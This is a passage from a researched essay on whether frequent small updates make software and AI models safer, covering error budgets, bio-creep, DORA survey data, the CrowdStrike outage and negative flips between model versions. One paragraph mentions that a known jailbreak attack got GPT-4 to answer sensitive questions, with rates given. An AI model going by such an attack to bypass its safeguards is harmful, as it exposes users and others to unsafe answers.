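Giving both versions the same questions helps, because the developer can then ignore every question on which they agree. If half of the old version's bad answers are still bad in the new one, the number of questions needed to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% drops from 7,700 to about 4,700. (The answers that have newly gone bad are negative flips, cases the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.)

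Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this method on compressed versions of open models and detected a loss of 0.3 percentage points with about 20,000 questions. They also found that rerunning an unchanged model changed the score on 1.3% of questions, and that harmless changes to the hardware or serving software changed it on up to 2.8%. Because some answers change even when the model hasn't been damaged, a developer needs to check whether more answers got worse than got better.

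Developers who accept every small apparent gain often accept updates that bring no real improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates to conventional prediction models, which are much simpler than chatbots, and checked each accepted update on data not used to choose it. Among updates that seemed to improve the score by half a point or less, between 38% and 64% brought no real improvement, depending on the collection of datasets. Among those that seemed to gain more than two points, at most 4% were false. The overall share of false improvements was between 12.5% and 25.6%. It fell to 1.7% or less under a stricter rule, which judged each update on data not used to select it and required a clear margin. But such a rule rejects many small updates, including some good ones.

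Frequent releases also produce more false alarms. A developer that tracks 20 metrics over 12 releases a year makes 240 comparisons. Even if the model never gets better or worse, on average about 12 of these will show a significant change at the 5% level, compared with one for a single yearly release. About half of these changes will look like improvements. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may dismiss the next alarm.

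The developer can demand stronger evidence for each alarm by dividing the 5% threshold by 240. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to at most 5%, but it raises the sample needed to detect the half-point rise from 7,700 answers to about 20,400. Sensitivity also depends on how the developer combines its metrics. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all tasks was most sensitive when a loss was spread across them, while looking at the largest single drop worked best when only one task had got worse.

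Sun and colleagues propose a lifetime budget for errors. The first proposed update may use about 61% of it, the second 15% and the twelfth 0.4%, and the shares shrink fast enough that even an endless series stays within the total. They also test each proposal on newly simulated data, since a developer that reuses one benchmark can end up fitting the model to it. In two experiments, they had Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten successive updates to an automated data analyst that was supposed to raise false positives at most 5% of the time. Without checks, the false positive rate reached 9.8% on one task and 18.3% on the other. With the budget, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the analyst was 82% and 96% as able to find real effects as it would have been with the best valid updates.

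That is good evidence that frequent updating doesn't have to mean losing control of errors. But it comes from a setting where researchers can simulate unlimited data and know the right answer every time, which nobody can do for a conversation with a distressed user.

### Bio-creep

A test that works perfectly can still let a model get steadily worse if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the release rule allows a loss of up to half a percentage point in exchange for other benefits. If twelve updates in a year each lose the full half point, the model ends the year at 84%, even though every release followed the rule.

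Medical researchers call this bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial only has to show that a new treatment, which may be cheaper or easier to take, isn't much worse than the existing one. If the new treatment passes and becomes the standard, the next one can be even less effective and still pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with a chain of four treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart valves and coronary stents when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

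In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether the same thing would happen to medical algorithms that manufacturers can update easily. They simulated six policies for approving changes to a diagnostic algorithm and measured the algorithm's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Most of the policies required evidence that a new version was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

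In one simulation, they tried to provoke bio-creep. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so both were lower after two steps. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. They ran each simulation 50 times.

| Policy | Final specificity, declining proposals | Final specificity, mixed proposals |
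|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit expected bad approvals | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| The same, with more allowance after a proven improvement | 78.2% | 79.9% |

When the proposed updates were getting worse, comparing each one with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and specificity fell by nearly seven points and sensitivity by just over seven. This could happen without any individual test going wrong, because each version was acceptable compared with the one before it.

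Comparing each proposal with the original version prevented most of that decline, but it worked badly when the proposals were mixed. The original model in that simulation was weak, so almost any proposal could beat it, and the policy approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced. The two policies that compared each proposal with every previously approved version did well in both cases.

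A chatbot developer can do the same by keeping an old snapshot running for tests and comparing every new version with both the snapshot and the current version. If no version may score more than half a point below the snapshot, the total permitted loss stays at half a point however many updates there are. The developer should move to a newer snapshot only when a version has proved clearly better, or the reference will become as easy to beat as the weak original was. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that migraine drug trials base the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original results against placebo.

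A fixed reference also solves part of the sampling problem. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 90% to 89.5% takes about 58,000 answers per version, while detecting the accumulated fall from 90% to 84% takes fewer than 500. So a developer that can't collect enough answers to detect each small loss can still detect the total, as long as it has kept January's version to compare with December's.

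This protection delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, approving everything gave an average specificity of 79.0% over the period, while comparing each proposal with every approved version under the error limit gave 75.3%. The method also failed when the patient population kept changing in ways that altered which version was best. In that case it ended at 63.2%, while never updating would have given 77.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only when the data stay similar over time. People's use of chatbots changes, so a developer would have to refresh its test questions and run the old snapshot on the new ones.

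Feng and colleagues didn't think an automatic policy could limit errors forever without holding back too many good updates. They suggested that experts review the algorithm thoroughly every couple of years and that an automatic policy approve small changes in between. In December 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, began a project with Feng on safe ways to change such algorithms, according to the agency's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

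### When each policy wins

Under the formula, n releases a year are safer than one whenever A is greater than nc. Monthly releases are therefore safer if shipping the whole year's changes at once would do more than twelve times as much harm as the fixed risk of a single release. With A = 36 and c = 1, the total is 15 for monthly releases and 37 for one annual release. With A = 10 and c = 1, monthly releases are slightly worse, with a total of 12.8 compared with 11.

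That test assumes that c stays the same as the number of releases grows, which requires adequate testing of every small release. If the developer divides one year's testing among twelve releases, c rises with each added release, and the best number of releases falls. The developer also needs a fixed reference version, and faults must show up before the next update. When those conditions hold and harm grows faster than step size, frequent small updates are the safer policy.

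Infrequent releases do better when harm is merely proportional to the size of the change, when releasing is itself risky, or when a proper test takes months of expert work. They also do better when faults take months to appear, because a yearly schedule leaves time to find the cause before the next release.

A developer can use different schedules for different kinds of update. System prompts are easy to restore, so c may be low enough for monthly or more frequent edits. Post-training can have side effects, so each round needs much wider testing and fresh human ratings, and the best number of rounds per year is probably smaller.

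## Do software teams that release more often break less?

Software teams that release often tend to report that a smaller share of their releases fail. It is much less clear that releasing often is the reason, and these teams can still have more failures per year because they make more releases.

### How DORA ranks software teams

The largest body of evidence comes from DORA, a research programme owned by Google since 2018. DORA regularly surveys technology workers about the main application or service they work on. Until 2025 it sorted their teams by four measures. Deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes into live use, and lead time is how long finished code takes to get there. Change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a fault needing immediate repair or rollback, and recovery time is how long the team takes to fix such a fault. Faults caught before a change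 goes live don't count.

DORA uses cluster analysis to group people whose four answers are similar, rather than deciding in advance what counts as a good score. The method doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, as RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024) explains, so the researchers name the groups after they emerge. (RedMonk is an analyst firm, and Google is one of its clients.) The dividing lines move from year to year, and in 2022 there was no "elite" group.

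About 3,000 people answered the 2024 survey. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Deploys | Lead time | Change failure rate | Recovery time | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | Under a day | 5% | Under an hour | 19% |
| High | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | 20% | Under a day | 22% |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 10% | Under a day | 35% |
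| Low | Monthly to six-monthly | One to six months | 40% | A week to a month | 25% |

The elite group deployed 182 times as often as the low group, with a lead time 127 times shorter. Its deployments failed an eighth as often, and it recovered 2,293 times faster. The contrast was similar in 2019, when elite teams' deployments failed a seventh as often and the teams recovered 2,604 times faster. But that year the elite, high and medium groups all had failure rates in the same band, 0–15%, compared with 46–60% for the low group. Among the top three groups, faster teams were not noticeably less likely to have a deployment fail.

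### Failures per release and failures per year

The 2024 multiples imply that an elite team has roughly 23 times as many failed deployments a year as a low-performing team, because it deploys 182 times as often and each deployment is an eighth as likely to fail (182 ÷ 8). But the elite team recovers 2,293 times faster, so its users spend only about a hundredth as long with something broken.

Suppose a low-performing team deploys four times a year and takes two weeks to recover from a failure. It has 1.6 failures a year and about 540 hours of degraded service. The corresponding elite team deploys 728 times a year and has 36 failures, but only about five hours of degraded service. The elite team is far safer if harm builds up for as long as a fault stays in service, but its 36 failures may well be worse than 1.6 if each fault does its damage at once.

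The change failure rate also falls automatically when a team splits its work into smaller releases. Suppose every individual change has a 5% chance of causing a failure. A team that ships each change separately has a change failure rate of 5%, the same as DORA's elite group. A team that ships ten changes at a time has a rate of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

which is the low group's figure. Both teams write equally good code, and over a year's work their users meet the same number of faults on average. So the whole eightfold gap between the elite and low groups could arise without any difference in the quality of individual changes.

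The slow teams' individual changes might be more reliable. If both groups did the same amount of work, each release from a slow team would contain as much work as 182 releases from an elite team. A fault rate of only about 0.3% per change would then be enough to make 40% of the slow team's releases fail. Slow teams may well get less done, though. DORA's four measures don't include the size of a release, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from bundling more changes into each one.

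### The fast group that failed more often

In the 2024 results, the high group deployed more often than the medium group but had twice the failure rate (20% compared with 10%), an exception to the usual pattern. Both groups recovered in under a day. At those rates, a team in the high group that deploys twice a week would have about 21 failures a year, while a team in the medium group that deploys twice a month would have two or three.

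DORA deliberately gave the better label to the faster of these groups, and suggested that the medium group might benefit from deploying more often. It also wrote that there is probably no universal answer to whether a team should deploy more often or fail less, because this depends on the application and what its users expect. DORA's ranking seems reasonable for an app that lists film times, but it should probably be reversed for a service whose failures can injure people.

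Even so, DORA wrote that speed and stability were correlated in all four groups. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told RedMonk that the correlation held within each group and that the difference between the groups was unexpected. Something similar had happened in 2016, when the medium group had a worse failure rate than the low group. DX (2024), a company that measures developer productivity, wrote that speed and quality had seemed less closely related for a few years.

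Change failure rate had long correlated strongly with the other three measures, but DORA's statistical tests didn't support combining it with them into a single factor. In 2024 DORA added rework rate, the share of a team's deployments that were unplanned and made only to fix a bug users had encountered. Together, the two rates measured stability more reliably.

DORA also moved recovery time from its stability measure to its speed measure, alongside lead time and deployment frequency. Earlier claims that speed and stability go together had counted quick recovery as stability, which probably made the link look stronger than failure rates alone would have. Under the new grouping, speed and stability differed for more than half of the teams in DORA's 2024 survey.

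### Seven profiles and the effect of AI

DORA dropped the four tiers in 2025. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) explains that delivery measures show what is happening but not why, since a team may deploy rarely because of old code, slow approvals or exhausted staff. DORA therefore found seven profiles by grouping nearly 5,000 respondents on eight measures, including burnout, product performance, speed and instability.

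Nearly 40% of respondents fell into two profiles that were fast and stable. DORA takes this as strong evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. It does show that a team can have both, but a slow team wouldn't necessarily become more stable by speeding up, and the other profiles don't suggest that it would. Another 15% fell into a profile that DORA called "stable and methodical". They released slowly, had reliable systems and good products, and reported little burnout. A further 11% delivered regular updates on unstable systems, and 7% were both slow and unstable. DORA cites this last group as a warning about speed without stability, even though it describes the group as slow.

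Failures were common across the whole sample. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes degraded service, and 57% said they usually recovered within a day.

The spread of AI coding tools partly tests what happens when teams start producing more changes. According to RedMonk, DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput (the speed at which teams deliver changes) and a 7.2% fall in stability. By 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, heavier use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Harvey told TechTarget that the year's improvement was real but not huge.

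DORA suggested that teams had adapted to the extra speed before their underlying systems could handle it safely. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) wrote in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that AI amplifies whatever is already there, so strong teams improve with it while struggling teams do not. This isn't a clean test of release frequency, because AI may make changes larger as well as more numerous. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing software faster makes it more stable by itself.

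*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which DORA still listed as its latest report in July 2026, is a guide to estimating the financial return on AI tools. It relies on DORA's 2025 research and doesn't add a new test. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculation includes a $344,000 loss from downtime because it assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. The increase is only an assumption for the example, but it shows that DORA expects the rate to rise.

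### Before and after at Firefox and Facebook

Studies that follow one company as it starts releasing more often avoid some of the problems of comparing different teams. In 2011 Mozilla switched its Firefox web browser from major versions that often took a year or more to a new version every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch on crash rates, bugs reported after release, and median uptime, which is how long the browser typically ran before it crashed.

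Under the six-week schedule, users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. However, the browser crashed sooner after people started it, and Mozilla fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs. In a 2015 follow-up that included feedback from Mozilla staff, Khomh and colleagues attributed part of this to developers passing harder bugs on to later versions. Mozilla may therefore have fixed bugs faster partly because it fixed the easier ones first.

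Mozilla released a new version every six weeks but tested each one for longer than that. After development, each version spent six weeks with one group of early users and another six with a larger group before it reached the general public, so Mozilla had several versions in progress at once. A developer can use the same method when a staged rollout takes longer than the gap between releases, provided it can track which version caused which fault.

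The switch also changed what Mozilla tested. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012. Under the faster schedule, testers covered a narrower range but looked more deeply at the features and regressions that carried the most risk. Building a large community of testers also became harder. Narrower testing works well if the developer knows where the risks are, but it is more likely to miss faults in parts of the program that nobody thought had changed.

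Facebook went further than Mozilla by using continuous deployment, in which engineers released small changes throughout the day. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes the practice at Facebook and at OANDA, a currency-trading company. During the study, Facebook's engineering staff grew about twentyfold and its code base about fiftyfold, but productivity per developer did not fall. The number of critical problems caused by deployments stayed almost constant as deployments increased.

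That is stronger evidence than a falling change failure rate, because Facebook was shipping more code in total and couldn't have got this result simply by dividing the same work into smaller pieces. But the company was also improving its tools and hiring experienced engineers, and there was no similar company with a slow release schedule to compare it with. Several of the researchers worked at Facebook or OANDA, which gave them access to the records but also a stake in the result.

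*Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) followed a change in release frequency more directly, using seven years of data on the company's mobile apps. Over four of those years, Facebook went from releasing its Android app every eight weeks to every week. Rossi and colleagues found that release frequency did not directly affect quality, and that feedback from employees and volunteer testers, who received versions early, was critical to keeping quality up.

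These company studies suggest that a well-equipped company can release much more often without breaking much more. That is a more modest claim than the one DORA's rankings support, and none of the studies shows that releasing more often itself prevented faults.

### Does speed cause stability?

DORA's evidence comes from what people say about their own teams. In 2025 it asked approximately what percentage of changes had degraded the service. People might have answered from a dashboard or from memory. DORA says precision isn't always necessary, because teams generally know whether they are getting better or worse. That may be good enough for a team tracking its own progress, but comparisons between companies depend on people using the same definition of a failure. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) also asks whether employees will admit to their employer that they are becoming less effective.

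Records from software tools don't always match the surveys. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports, from the company's own analysis of such records, that developers using AI assistants got 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted, but their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. DORA's survey respondents reported that AI use went with faster delivery. The two samples differ and Faros AI sells products in this area, so its analysis doesn't prove the survey wrong, but it does suggest that people can feel work speed up locally when the organisation as a whole isn't delivering faster.

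Even if every survey answer were accurate, it would be unclear whether frequent releases make software more stable or stability lets teams release more often. Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls in his foreword to the 2025 report that deployments once involved hundreds of risky manual steps and caused such chaos that companies dared to do them only once a year. In that account, instability caused the slow schedule. A team whose releases keep failing has good reason to release less often, so slow, unstable teams would appear in the survey even if release frequency had no effect on stability.

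Good testing can also make teams both faster and more stable. Kim writes that the teams that deployed many times a day needed automated builds, automated tests, close monitoring of live systems, and software divided into parts that teams could change independently. Suppose half of all teams have these things, deploy daily and see 5% of their changes fail, while the other half lack them, deploy monthly and see 30% fail. A survey would find a strong link between speed and stability. But if a manager ordered a monthly team to deploy daily without improving its tests, there would be no reason to expect its failure rate per change to fall.

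Rossi and colleagues think, however, that more frequent deployment forces a company to automate its release process. If they are right, automation is partly a result of releasing often, and statistically controlling for it would understate the benefit of frequent releases. A team that does something risky every day also gets far more practice than one that does it once a year. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the music service reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as its code changes increased. But this benefit depends on the company making such improvements to its process, and DORA's findings on AI suggest that many teams had not yet caught up.

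Survivorship adds a further bias. Suppose a team tries daily releases, causes several outages and returns to a quarterly schedule. In the next survey it appears as a slow team with a poor record, although the daily releases caused some of the damage. A company that failed doesn't appear at all. Published case studies have the same problem. Facebook had good reason to share a method that worked, but a company that tried continuous deployment and gave up would be less likely to publish its failure rates.

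A convincing test would randomly assign similar teams to fast and slow schedules, give them the same testing tools, and measure the harm to users over a year, but few companies would let researchers choose their release schedules. The existing evidence shows that frequent releases aren't necessarily less reliable, but it doesn't establish that a developer can make its product safer just by releasing more often.

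### CrowdStrike's routine update

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. In 2024 it updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program went through extensive testing and a staged rollout, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. CrowdStrike also sent small content files several times a day to help Falcon recognise new attacks. These files got lighter checks and went to all customers at once.

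At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed Windows computers. In a technical analysis published that August, the company explained that the file called for 21 pieces of information, but its Falcon program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have. Because Falcon ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automated checker should have rejected the file, but a separate fault in the checker let it through.

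The mismatch between 20 and 21 had existed since February. CrowdStrike had released four files of the same type in March and April without trouble, because none of them required the missing piece of information. It gave their success as one reason for trusting the July file, although those files had shown only that nothing had yet triggered the fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Many crashed computers could not restart properly to receive the corrected file, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

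An event like this would barely affect DORA's measures. A company that ships three content files a day and has one such failure in a year has a change failure rate of about 0.1%, far below the elite group's 5%. If it counted recovery as the time taken to withdraw the file, 78 minutes would look good too. Neither figure reflects how many people were affected or how severe the damage was.

Testing the file on a few computers would probably have revealed the fault before release, because it crashed ordinary Windows machines soon after they received it. A crash is much easier to notice than a chatbot giving slightly worse advice. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million devices and waited for crash reports, about 85,000 would have been affected. After the outage, CrowdStrike kept sending frequent content updates but began releasing them in stages and gave customers more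 control over when they received them.

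## Does the software evidence apply to AI models?

Small software releases are easier to manage than large ones partly because engineers can trace a fault to its cause. CrowdStrike's engineers, for example, could trace their 2024 outage to a mismatch between one file and the program that read it. Engineers can read the difference between two versions, and they can usually change one part of a program without affecting the rest. Tests either pass or fail, and a serious fault often causes a crash or an error message soon after release. Reinstalling the old version restores the old behaviour.

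DORA's finding that fast teams can also be stable comes from software that mostly meets these conditions. A trained model meets some only partly and others hardly at all.

### Reading and isolating a change

When a programmer changes ten lines of a large program, a colleague can read those lines before they ship. Post-training may slightly adjust billions of numbers in a model, and nobody can read the adjustments and work out how the model's behavior will change. The developer has to run the old and new versions on the same questions and compare the answers, which can miss changes that those questions don't test. A system prompt is easier to check because it is plain text. But an instruction to be more conversational might also change how the model delivers bad news, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the wording alone.

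Training changes are also harder to confine than typical software changes. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, gave open models narrow updates, such as extra training in medicine or law, and compared the old and new versions on mostly multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. Only about 7–36% of the answers that changed were in the area the update was meant to affect. After one medical update, 9.9% of the non-medical answers changed and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, although accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

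The closest equivalent Usama and Qadir found to a readable record of changes was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old model's. Across 256 trained variants, the divergence outside the intended area had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of unintended changes there. A developer can use it to detect that an update has changed the model outside the intended area, but not to tell whether those changes are harmful.

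More rounds of training also create more chances to undo earlier work. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that each round of post-training can erode what previous rounds established, although some of the apparent loss can be recovered.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that an update breaks, and a positive flip is one that it fixes. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips. Other researchers had already used this measure for image recognition when Xie, Lai and colleagues applied it to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They found negative flips across the tasks in GLUE, a standard language benchmark.

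Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, while 3% of cases get worse. Every case falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87% | 3% |
| Old version wrong | 5% | 5% |

The old version's accuracy is 87 + 3 = 90%, and the new version's is 87 + 5 = 92%. The 87% that both versions get right cancels out when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

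change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

or 2 = 5 − 3. If a hundred million people each asked one such question a day, five million would get a right answer where the old version would have given a wrong one, and three million would get the opposite. A developer that published only the accuracy scores would report a two-point improvement.

Accuracy scores alone don't determine how many cases got worse. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the negative flip rate (the share of cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) could be anywhere from 0% to 8%, because the new version gets 8% of cases wrong in total.

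*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured negative flips in small open language models by giving the old and new versions of each model the same extra training for a task, then comparing their answers. The results below are for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The positive flip rates follow from the equation above.

| Update | Accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips |
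|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 39.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | 72.2% to 71.5% | 10.5% | 9.8% |

Llama's score barely changed, yet about one answer in five switched between right and wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues found that more answers went from right to wrong when the gain in accuracy was smaller. This is partly because a weak model such as Phi 1 has few correct answers that could become wrong. But it also means a developer can't call an update small just because the model's score hardly changed.

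These updates replaced the base model, so they were larger than most of ChatGPT's in-place updates. But *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% even from minor changes such as a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

To reduce negative flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights added to the new model. During training, when the adapted model predicted the wrong next piece of text, they pushed it towards the old model's prediction, and when it was right, they kept it close to the new model's. For the Llama update, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

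The adapter worked best when the two versions had similar scores, which makes it promising for frequent updates. It did little for the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, and it slightly increased the flips on HellaSwag for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that an adapter could carry over the old model's biases. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a method for image classifiers has a related drawback, since protecting the categories a model already knows may make it learn new ones less well.

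### Flips in newer models

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab provide more recent figures for commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), they had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the negative flip rate was only 2.3%. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini it was 28.0%. (They describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but accuracy fell by about 21 points, which is possible only if it is a share of all grades. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.)

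Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within three and a half months, and the flip rates generally fell from one update to the next. This is some of the best evidence that small updates to AI models change less than large ones, although it comes from one model family and one task. Some of the 2.3% flip rate may be noise, since Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged model altered the score on 1.3% of questions.

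Small flip rates can add up. A case that is right in January and wrong in December must have flipped in at least one update, so the yearly flip rate can't exceed the sum of the monthly rates. With twelve updates at 2.3% each, it could be as high as 27.6%. The true figure would probably be lower because some cases would flip back. But users of the monthly versions would encounter those temporary faults, while users who got a single release in December would not.

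The same update can also affect two customers very differently if their prompts differ. When Yu and colleagues used a longer prompt that made the models grade each passage against a set of questions, the flip rate for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, and the update raised accuracy instead of lowering it. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the longer prompt raised the flip rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. A developer can't test every prompt its customers have written, so it can't give them a single flip rate that applies to everyone.

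*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 by asking each 2,000 exam-style questions ten times, to separate real changes from noise. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in law, psychology and economics. Testing each version only once would have missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found would have been noise.

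Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found no single sign that predicted which cases an update would damage across every task and update they examined. All six updates raised average accuracy, by between 4 and 29 points, but also caused negative flips, in which the new model gets wrong a question the old one got right. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for instance, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the two versions helped more with code and difficult mathematics.

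### What counts as getting worse?

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general, although some news outlets ran headlines saying that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

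In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the models had lost ability. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from the base model, from its behaviour, which post-training can easily change. The June version of GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted every such answer as a failure. After later removing the extra text, Chen and colleagues found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

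The prime-number test had a similar problem. At first Chen and colleagues asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-primes and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen and colleagues then added non-primes of their own and still found that accuracy dropped from 84% to 51%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which are easy to recognise as non-prime. The June version had also stopped showing its working when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

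But a change of format can do damage. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken with the June version, even though the code itself was better. The June version was also harder to misuse. When Chen and colleagues tried a well-known attack for getting round its safeguards, it answered 31% of sensitive questions, compared with 78% in March. A customer couldn't adopt the stronger safeguards without the new formatting, but might have been able to if they had been separate changes to a program.

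Customers can at least test for the faults that would hurt them most. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that each customer write down what its product requires, group its tests by type of risk, and refuse any new version that fails a group. For example, a company might require all data to be in a valid format and at least 95% of its database code to pass its tests. Customers can refuse a new version only while the old one remains available.

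Chishti and colleagues tested the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the web interface. Code for logins and database queries mostly kept working, but structured data often changed format. The test was too small to show how often updates cause such faults. A model that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, so five runs can't confirm a 95% pass rate. Some comparisons were also between small and large models rather than successive versions of one model.

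Ordinary conversation has no equivalent of a valid data format. Usama and Qadir found that changing how the server grouped requests altered the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's chat replies. A developer comparing two versions would therefore find many differences even if the two were identical, and someone would have to judge which ones mattered.

### Slow failures and incomplete rollbacks

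A chatbot that becomes slightly too agreeable doesn't crash, and each of its replies may look acceptable on its own. The harm may appear only after weeks of conversation, when a user relies on its advice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can also fail in ways that tests of single answers miss. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minor early error can lead to serious actions later. Suppose an update raises the chance of a serious mistake from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. That increase is hard to detect in single answers, but over a task of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one serious mistake rises from 9.5% to 18%.

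A developer can restore the old weights exactly, but doing so also removes the update's improvements, which may outweigh the fault. In Yu and colleagues' test, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong. Moving back did the same to 21.8%, which was more than half of the grades Llama 3.1 got right. Reversing a small update usually loses fewer improvements, so this part of the software argument applies to AI models.

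A developer could also keep both versions running and send only the riskiest questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of questions. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes cancelled out most or all of the benefit.

### Can a developer guarantee a safe update?

Some researchers want to prove in advance that an update won't break something important. The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), by Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, starts with a measurable requirement, such as an error rate of no more than 10% on a certain task. It then calculates a range around the current weights in which every version of the model meets the requirement. The developer can train the model on any data and by any method. If the new weights fall outside the safe range, the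 method moves them to the nearest point inside it.

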